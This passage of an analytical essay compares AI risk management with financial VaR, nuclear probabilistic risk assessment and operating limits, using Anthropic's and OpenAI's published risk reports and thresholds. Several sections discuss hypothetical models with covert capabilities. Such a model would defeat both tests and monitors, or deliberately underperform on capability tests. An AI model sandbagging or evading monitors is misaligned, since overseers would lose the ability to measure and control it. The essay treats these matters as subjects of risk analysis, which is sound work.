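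More than a decade after the first proposal, the largest financial centres still haven't switched from VaR to expected shortfall. In October 2025 the Basel Committee reported that the revised market-risk standards were in effect in nearly 40% of 27 member jurisdictions. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed replacing the VaR-based measure. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

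The European Union plans to apply its version of the Basel III market risk rules from 1 January 2027. But the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026) describes a multiplier that would shield banks hurt by the rules from the effect on their capital for three years, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The Bank of England has delayed the new internal-model rules until 2028 (IFR, 2025). Both institutions pointed to delays elsewhere. Regulators have known for many years that VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, but none of them wants its own banks to pay for fixing this before banks elsewhere do.

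### Extreme value theory

Expected shortfall is only as accurate as the estimate of the tail, and five data points give a poor one. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extends the tail beyond the observed data. Dutch engineers use it to set the height of sea dikes for floods far worse than any on record.

In its most common form, the analyst picks a high threshold u and looks only at losses above it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a very wide range of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

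P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the probability of large losses falls exponentially. When ξ is positive it falls much more slowly, and when ξ reaches 1 the average loss is infinite, so the expected shortfall is too. This approach has an advantage over a bell curve because the analyst estimates the tail from large losses rather than from thousands of ordinary days.

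But the answer is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a bank has 1,000 days of data, 50 of them with losses above $10 million, and estimates β at $5 million. The loss it should expect to exceed on one day in 100,000 is about $208 million if ξ is 0.3 and about $707 million if ξ is 0.5. With 50 observations, the standard error of ξ is nearly 0.2, so the bank couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The theory also assumes that the same process produces both the largest losses observed so far and the larger ones still to come. This is fairly reasonable for storm surges in the North Sea, at least without climate change, but it was not for American mortgages in 2006, because lenders had recently started making a much worse kind of loan.

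### What the calculation would need for AI

To calculate VaR or expected shortfall for a frontier model, a developer would need a history of losses, a process stable enough for that history to be relevant, and losses that fall on the company itself.

There is no history of the catastrophic losses that frontier safety frameworks cover. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list the lack of historical data among the main causes of uncertainty about AI risk. They add that capability scores can't replace these data, because a score is only an input to a risk estimate, like the size of a bank's position. Extreme value theory can't replace them either, because it needs at least some large losses to extrapolate from.

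The process isn't stable. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. It suggests financial markets as a better comparison than nuclear power because risk also changes quickly there. The comparison is right about the speed, but a bank gets a new profit or loss figure every evening and can correct its risk model within weeks. An AI developer may release several generations of models without observing a catastrophic loss or learning how close it came to one.

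Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, as AI Frontiers points out. If a company worth $500 billion caused an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose no more than the $500 billion, so the company's own expected shortfall would leave out at least nine-tenths of the harm. A regulator could fix this by counting everyone's losses, but would still lack the history and stable process that the measure requires.

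Insurers have the strongest commercial reason to solve these problems, but so far they have priced only the small losses and pulled back from covering large ones. In 2025 the start-up Armilla arranged policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a chatbot performs worse than it did in initial tests. Insurers can price this risk because they can measure the error rate beforehand and one customer's failure is fairly independent of another's.

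The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liability claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from a fault in one AI system. Hedge funds had the same problem in August 2007, when positions that had looked separate lost money at the same time.

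The newspaper also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California's frontier AI law uses to define a catastrophic risk. Insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate, so their reluctance doesn't prove that the risk is high, but it does suggest that nobody can price the tail risk confidently enough to insure it with their own money.

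Banking rules cover risks with too little data to model. When a risk factor has too few real prices, the Basel Committee makes the bank hold capital against a severe scenario instead. If the bank can't produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. A bank that lacks data therefore needs more capital, which gives it a reason to find some. AI developers mostly face no such consequence for missing data. Applying the rule directly to AI would be hard, though, because the most a bank can lose on a loan is the amount it lent, and nobody can set a useful upper limit on the harm from an engineered pathogen.

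## Probabilistic risk assessment: accidents that have not happened yet

Nuclear engineers also lacked a history of losses in the early 1970s. No large American power reactor had melted down, but they could count how often pumps failed to start and valves stuck. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses such counts to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. It combines the failure probabilities of the parts and barriers whose failure could lead to the accident.

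### From a failed pump to a yearly probability

The analyst begins with an initiating event, something that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling about once in ten years, a yearly chance of 0.1. It has two backup pumps, A and B, and either can cool the plant alone. Each fails one time in 100 when needed.

An event tree follows the initiating event forward and splits at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works.

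| Path | Calculation | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Only the last path damages the plant, so the yearly chance of an accident is one in 100,000.

The one-in-100 figure for each pump comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Pump A fails if its motor doesn't start (0.005), its valve sticks (0.003) or it has no electricity (0.002). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities to get 0.01. (The error from adding is tiny when the probabilities are small.) If a failure needs several causes at once, the analyst multiplies instead. A fault tree for a real reactor can have thousands of entries.

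The equipment failure probabilities at the bottom of the tree come from operating records. If operators at similar plants have tried to start this kind of motor 600 times and it failed three times, the estimated probability of failure is 0.005 per attempt. When a plant has little data of its own, analysts start from the industry's record and adjust the estimate as the plant gains experience. Human error is harder to estimate, because the chance that a tired operator misreads a dial depends on the dial, the operator and the conditions at the time. Analysts estimate it from simulator exercises and judgement.

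Every input is uncertain, so the estimate should be a range rather than the single figure of one in 100,000. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the three numbers in the last row of the table is right to within a factor of three. A Monte Carlo simulation can combine these ranges, as banks do for trading losses. If the errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the accident runs from about one in 670,000 to one in 15,000.

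### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the two pumps' failure chances assumes that pump B is no more likely to fail when pump A has failed. But suppose both pumps get their electricity through one switchboard, and half of each pump's electrical failures start there. Then one failure in ten hits both pumps at once. That shared part has a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for each pump's separate failures:

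chance that both fail = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

yearly chance of an accident = 0.1 × 0.00108 ≈ 1 in 9,300

This is nearly eleven times worse than the first answer. Each pump is as reliable as before, so testing the pumps one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much extra equipment can reduce the risk. A third identical pump would cut the risk to one in ten million if all failures were independent. But if it runs off the same switchboard, the risk falls only from one in 9,300 to about one in 10,000. A diesel pump in another building would help much more, even if it were less reliable than the electric ones.

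The shared fraction is also the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Single pumps fail often enough for analysts to estimate a rate, but joint failures are rare, and many come from a cause that nobody had listed. When analysts have no better estimate, they often start by assuming a shared fraction of one in ten.

### WASH-1400 and its critics

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead the first full study of this kind. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, covered two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that most melts would harm few people. According to its executive summary, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed 1,000.

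While the study was still in draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which were separate on an engineer's diagram but had cables running through the same room. Operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water.

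WASH-1400 did allow for shared causes, but crudely. When the analysts couldn't tell how closely two failures were linked, they calculated the chance of both happening, first assuming no link and then a complete link, and took the geometric mean. For the two pumps above, the two chances are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the estimate is 0.001. This is close to the figure calculated from the switchboard, but the method doesn't guarantee a close match.

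In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC, which had taken over the study. The group considered the method an advance and wanted regulators to use it more, but could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was certain that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

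The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March. A relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its ranking of the dangers was therefore useful, even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. Regulators took PRA much more seriously after the accident.

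Analysts could also check probabilistic risk assessments against near misses. In 1982 a study for the NRC examined incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated how close each had come to severe core damage. It put the yearly chance of such damage at roughly one in 200 to one in 600 per reactor, many times the WASH-1400 figure. The industry said this was far too high, and much of the total came from Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island. But the study meant both sides could debate actual incidents as well as fault trees.

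At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the backup generators started as designed. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded generators and switchboards at several reactors at once, and three cores melted. The operator's probabilistic studies had left out tsunamis, even though its staff had calculated in 2008 that one could reach 15.7 metres. Because the studies omitted this initiating event, better data on generators would have made no difference.

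By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 4,800 reactor-years, four times the WASH-1400 estimate of one in 20,000. Three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and Chernobyl's design was very different from those in WASH-1400. Still, the most damaging errors were leaving out possible causes of accidents and underestimating failures with a shared cause, and both made the estimated risk too low.

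### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why fault trees are hard to apply to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the results, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a breaker, an AI system may also find a way around the other safeguards and fail in a way that no analyst included in the tree. Developers also keep changing the system through further training. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

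One version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI starts with a long list of aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its tools and access allow it to do. Assessors go through the whole list instead of picking only widely discussed dangers. For each hazard, they trace a path from the system to a harm to society, working from both ends. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

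The estimates are ranges, typically an order of magnitude wide, because there is no record from which to calculate anything finer. An assessor might say that a step has between a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-100 chance. If an accident requires three steps and each has a tenfold range, the lowest and highest estimates of the accident's probability differ by a factor of 1,000. Such a result could help a developer decide which hazard to work on first, but it usually couldn't show that a model meets a tolerance of one in 10,000.

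The long list is a sensible response to failures like Fukushima, where the analysts left out a danger that other people at the company knew about. It helps less with dangers that nobody knows about, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous safety buffer for those.

### Modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a good place to try numbers because criminals attack every day and some of their victims report it. SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' frameworks, built nine models of AI-enabled attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each describes a kind of attacker, a kind of target and the steps of the attack, taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. The expected damage is a product:

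yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attacks per group by 50% and the chance of success from 5% to 7%, the total rises to $252 million. No single factor has risen by more than half, so a company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

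SaferAI links these factors to a model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. It used the Delphi method to ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor. In this method, each expert answers privately, sees the others' answers and reasons, and then may revise. A simulation draws from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage, which a regulator could compare with a numerical tolerance. The results pointed to more effective and faster attacks on a wider range of targets, though the mix of these effects varied between models.

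Risk estimates can depend heavily on which experts a company asks. The physicist Richard Feynman reported after the 1986 space shuttle *Challenger* accident that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers had put it near one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Companies can first test experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to those whose ranges contain the right answer about as often as the experts say they will. Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for AI.

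SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. They are cheap and can answer many questionnaires, but they were trained on much of the same text. As in the switchboard problem, twenty of them could agree because they share a mistake.

The step from a test score to a real attack is the weakest part of these risk models. No records show how much damage follows when an AI model's Cybench score rises by ten points, so the experts have to guess. Once AI models solve nearly every task in a test, the score also stops rising, even if their abilities keep improving. Unlike pumps, attackers also respond to safeguards. A criminal who finds one route blocked will try another, so the chance that a safeguard fails depends partly on how attackers adapt to it.

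SaferAI's best argument for publishing numbers anyway is that people can then find exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they can look for evidence on that point. If both only called the risk "moderate", they might never discover that they disagree.

A government could demand such estimates even for attacks with no precedent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would at least make people other than the developers estimate them.

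### What five industries do besides estimating

Touzet and colleagues surveyed risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet whatever its estimated chance of failure. For example, the maker of an American airliner must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause one. A tail held on by one bolt would fail the second requirement even if the maker calculated that the bolt breaks once in a trillion hours. This requirement protects passengers when the calculation is wrong.

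Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but they think developers can't yet supply the deterministic half. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a written design that an engineer could inspect. They therefore call for research into provably safe systems. For the probabilistic half, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to model systemic risks.

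### What developers publish

OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its governance framework doesn't give them, so outsiders can't check them. The company treats a model's score from a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. It also promises to record why it finds a model's risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail, which is the sort of record a PRA needs.

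Anthropic publishes far more of its reasoning and gives its conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Misaligned actions are roughly those that go against the developer's intentions or ethical standards. In February 2026 Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, puts the risk at "low" and mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2.

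The reasoning resembles an event tree. Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three types of misalignment and, for each, multiplies three factors:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, matches Anthropic's claims to these factors:

| Type of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
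|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure its terms, and points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Without definitions, the ratings cannot be multiplied. The product of two "low" factors is one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in 1,000.

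He also noticed that Anthropic's verbal ratings are inconsistent. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants during training, as "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it must be at least "low" too. Yet Anthropic says its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of "very low". Somebody would probably have caught this before publication if the ratings had been numbers.

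According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect greater uncertainty, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. If Anthropic had published a numerical range, it could have widened the range without changing the central estimate. Because it used only a verbal rating, it had to change the rating itself, and readers can't tell whether the estimated chance doubled or rose a hundredfold.

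Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the misalignment section. The model's review described the section as largely faithful but part of it as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. However, a reviewer from the same model family may share the blind spots of the models it assesses. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided a short outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

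Undefined words are an old problem. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and although they had all agreed to the sentence, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

A rating of "low" therefore commits Anthropic to very little. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with almost any meaning of the word, and one catastrophe wouldn't prove the rating wrong. A regulator can't compare it with a limit of one in 10,000, or with another company's "low". If Anthropic thinks a single number would be falsely precise, it could publish a wide range alongside its 186 pages of argument, or assign probability ranges to its words, as the UN's climate panel does. The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, which would be alarming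 for an AI catastrophe, so Anthropic would need a scale with much smaller numbers.

### Safeguards with a shared cause

In the clearest known common-cause failure at an AI developer, one ordinary software flag turned off two safeguards at Anthropic. One was a set of filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and the other logged suspicious exchanges for review. The August report disclosed that the flag, intended only for internal use, disabled both from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people hired by outside vendors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors were supposed to vet these people, but many had no checks that could have stopped even a less capable attacker.

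An analyst who multiplied the filter's and the reviewers' usual chances of missing something, as if they were independent, would have been as wrong as the one who ignored the switchboard, because both were certain to miss it while the flag was on.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, but concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind were now more likely. The second conclusion is right, because this failure went unnoticed for eleven months.

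The gap was open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. The Next Web reported that the assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since corrected its February weapons rating from "very low" to "low". The omission was similar to the failure to account for the tsunami in Fukushima's risk assessment, though the consequences were much less severe.

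Parts of the misalignment argument could also fail from a shared cause. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. If a model lacks these capabilities, tests that find no dangerous tendencies suggest it has none, and monitors should catch it if it does. A model with these capabilities could defeat both the tests and the monitors.

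Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model that passed its tests has a one-in-100 chance of being dangerously misaligned, and monitoring would miss a dangerous action one time in ten. Multiplied, these give one in 1,000. Now allow a 5% chance that the model can hide well. In that case, suppose the chance of misalignment is one in ten and monitoring fails nine times in ten:

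0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0055, or about 1 in 180

More than four-fifths of the total comes from the 5% case. Better monitoring of models that can't hide would barely change that total, so most of the effort should go into finding out whether models can hide. Anthropic's evidence on this comes largely from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions. But a model that was good at hiding might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. Evidence from a model's internal activity should help, since it depends less on what the model reveals.

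Nobody can yet guarantee that a model has no hidden abilities, so developers cannot yet hold the model itself to the deterministic requirements that Touzet and colleagues want. But those requirements could apply to the filters, logs and access controls around it, which are mostly conventional software that engineers can inspect. A developer could apply aviation's rule to these by allowing no single setting to disable both a safeguard and the record of its failure. Anthropic's flag would have broken that rule, and an engineer could have shown this without estimating any probability.

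## Limits and stop rules

Traders and reactor operators can't redo a risk assessment in the middle of a shift, so they work within limits set beforehand. A working limit has five parts: a measured quantity, a ceiling set in advance, an owner who enforces it, a required response to a breach, and a record of breaches. A stop rule is a limit whose required response is to halt.

A limit that lacks one of these parts tends to fail under pressure. If nobody sets the ceiling in advance, the people who want to continue will argue that the current level is fine, and they usually know more about it than the others making the decision. If a breach has no set consequence, the only response may be an email. If nobody keeps a record, managers may not notice that they have renewed a temporary exception every week for a year.

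### Trading desks and counterparties

Suppose a bank gives a trading desk a limit of $5 million on its one-day 99% VaR. Every evening, a risk department that doesn't report to the traders calculates the figure. If it reaches $4 million, a risk manager phones the head of the desk. If it exceeds $5 million, the desk must cut its positions by the next day or ask for a temporary increase, which has an expiry date. A small excess might need approval from the desk's risk manager, and a large one might need approval from the bank's chief risk officer. This process, which banks call escalation, lets them make exceptions, but only with approval from someone who doesn't earn a bonus from the position.

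Desks usually have limits besides VaR. One limit might cap the loss from a small rise in interest rates, another the size of any single position, and another the total loss in a month.

The Basel Committee also caps what a bank can have at stake with one borrower or trading partner, or a group of connected ones, at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. The cap falls to 15% when both sides are among the world's most systemically important banks. A bank with $40 billion of this capital can have at most $10 billion at stake with an ordinary company, even one that is almost certain to repay. A bank that exceeds the cap must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the excess rapidly. The cap doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of default, so a bad estimate can't weaken it. The rule exempts lending to governments, although they can also default.

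### Reactor operating limits

Every American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set its operating limits. The most serious are safety limits, such as a maximum pressure in the cooling system. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees.

Other limits specify what equipment must be working and how long the operator has to fix a problem. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, an operator who finds the cooling system leaking more than one gallon a minute from an unknown source has four hours to reduce the leak. If that fails, the operator must stop the chain reaction within six hours and have the reactor cold within 36. The operator typically has 72 hours to repair a broken emergency diesel generator. If the operator can't meet a requirement and the specifications give no other instructions,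 a default rule requires the operator to start preparing to shut down within an hour and stop the chain reaction within seven. The operator must notify the NRC within four hours of starting any shutdown that the specifications require.

The deadlines limit how long the plant runs with less protection. If a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average, the chance of losing it during a particular 72 hours is about one in 2,400, and the second generator should still work. Accepting that risk is usually safer than shutting down immediately, which also puts some strain on the plant. If the repairs took a month, the chance of losing outside power during them would be about ten times higher.

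These limits failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the coolant. The plant's unidentified leakage had risen but was still well below the limit of one gallon a minute. A stricter limit allowed no leakage through the vessel itself, but nobody had worked out that the coolant was coming from there. The NRC's staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but then let the owner wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

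### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio despite having many risk limits. The portfolio belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. It consisted of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Rival traders called Bruno Iksil, who ran the trades from London, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

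The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. One limit capped the loss from a small change in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The office exceeded it by 270% in early February and by more than 1,000% by mid-April. The breaches were measured and recorded, but staff argued that the limit was out of date and left the positions alone.

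In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office got back under its value-at-risk (VaR) limit by changing how it calculated VaR. In the middle of the month, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model that one of its own analysts had built. Its positions were the same, but its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That was below the office's own limit of $95 million, so the traders could buy more.

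The bank's model reviewers had approved the new model, but it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. JPMorgan's internal investigation found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

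The head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. Most of the loss came afterwards, because the positions were by then too large to sell without driving prices against the bank. An AI developer could have the same problem. It can halt a training run in seconds, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them or someone has stolen them.

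### Capability thresholds

AI developers' main substitute for these limits is the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also meet the same standard during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

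A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. These criteria describe the danger clearly enough, but "many" and "well-protected" aren't measurable limits.

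OpenAI first applied the label to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser, and it assembled an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. No score automatically determined whether Astra was Critical, so OpenAI had to judge the evidence as a whole.

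OpenAI handled that uncertainty fairly well. It began restricting work on Astra on 7 August, when, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not yet rule out the Critical level. A careful operator treats a broken gauge the same way, and restricting work before the level is known removes the temptation to keep testing until the result is convenient.

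Google DeepMind's equivalent is the critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets "alert thresholds" below these levels, which work like the trading desk's $4 million warning. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, not the critical level. An alert leads Google DeepMind to assess the model further and draw up a response plan, rather than carry out a response fixed in advance. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company also wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

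### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to have the strictest stop rule of the leading developers. It promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a list of measures it plans to take on its own and a second list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the second list alone.

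Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also done less than it hoped. The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that a developer who stopped alone might leave the field to less careful ones.

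Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes some promises to delay models. They apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

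If three companies are about to build such models and one has poor safeguards, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This situation is fairly likely, and it is roughly the one that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. The company does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that neither promise covers. It also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what competitors' systems already create. This is a sensible form of escalation, but it sets no limit on risk that the board can't exceed.

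The table compares the Critical cybersecurity threshold and the automated-research threshold with the desk's VaR limit and the reactor's leak limit.

| | Trading desk | Reactor | OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Anthropic, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One-day 99% VaR | Leakage from an unknown source | Ability to attack well-protected systems unaided | Ability to replace research staff, or the pace of AI progress |
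| Ceiling | $5 million | 1 gallon a minute | No number | All research staff, or twice the earlier pace |
| Who can change it | Senior risk managers | The NRC | OpenAI | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| Response | Cut positions by the next day or get approval | Reduce the leak in 4 hours or shut down | Sufficient safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | Outside review if the public report omits too much; delay in two scenarios |
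| Record | Internal log, open to supervisors | Reports to the NRC | Public posts and safety documents | Public risk reports every 3 to 6 months |

Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for a binding commitment to halt, even though they scored Anthropic's older, stricter policy.

### Correction or relaxation

Limits sometimes should change. Operators of many American nuclear plants have persuaded the NRC to let them take 14 days instead of 72 hours to repair a diesel generator. They submitted probabilistic risk assessments showing that the added risk was small, and the longer period lets them do major maintenance without shutting down the reactor. The regulator approved the looser limit before the operators relied on it.

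JPMorgan's staff also had a reasonable argument for the new VaR model, since they believed the old one overstated the risk. But the bank adopted the new model within days of breaching a limit, and the change brought measured risk back under that limit. If the bank had reported the figures from both models for a few months, its directors would have seen that the measured risk had halved while the portfolio was growing.

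When AI developers reword a limit, they could apply the old and new wording to the same model and publish both results. If the model breaches only the old wording, the change relaxes the limit in practice, even if it is justified. Someone who doesn't benefit from the change should then have to approve it.

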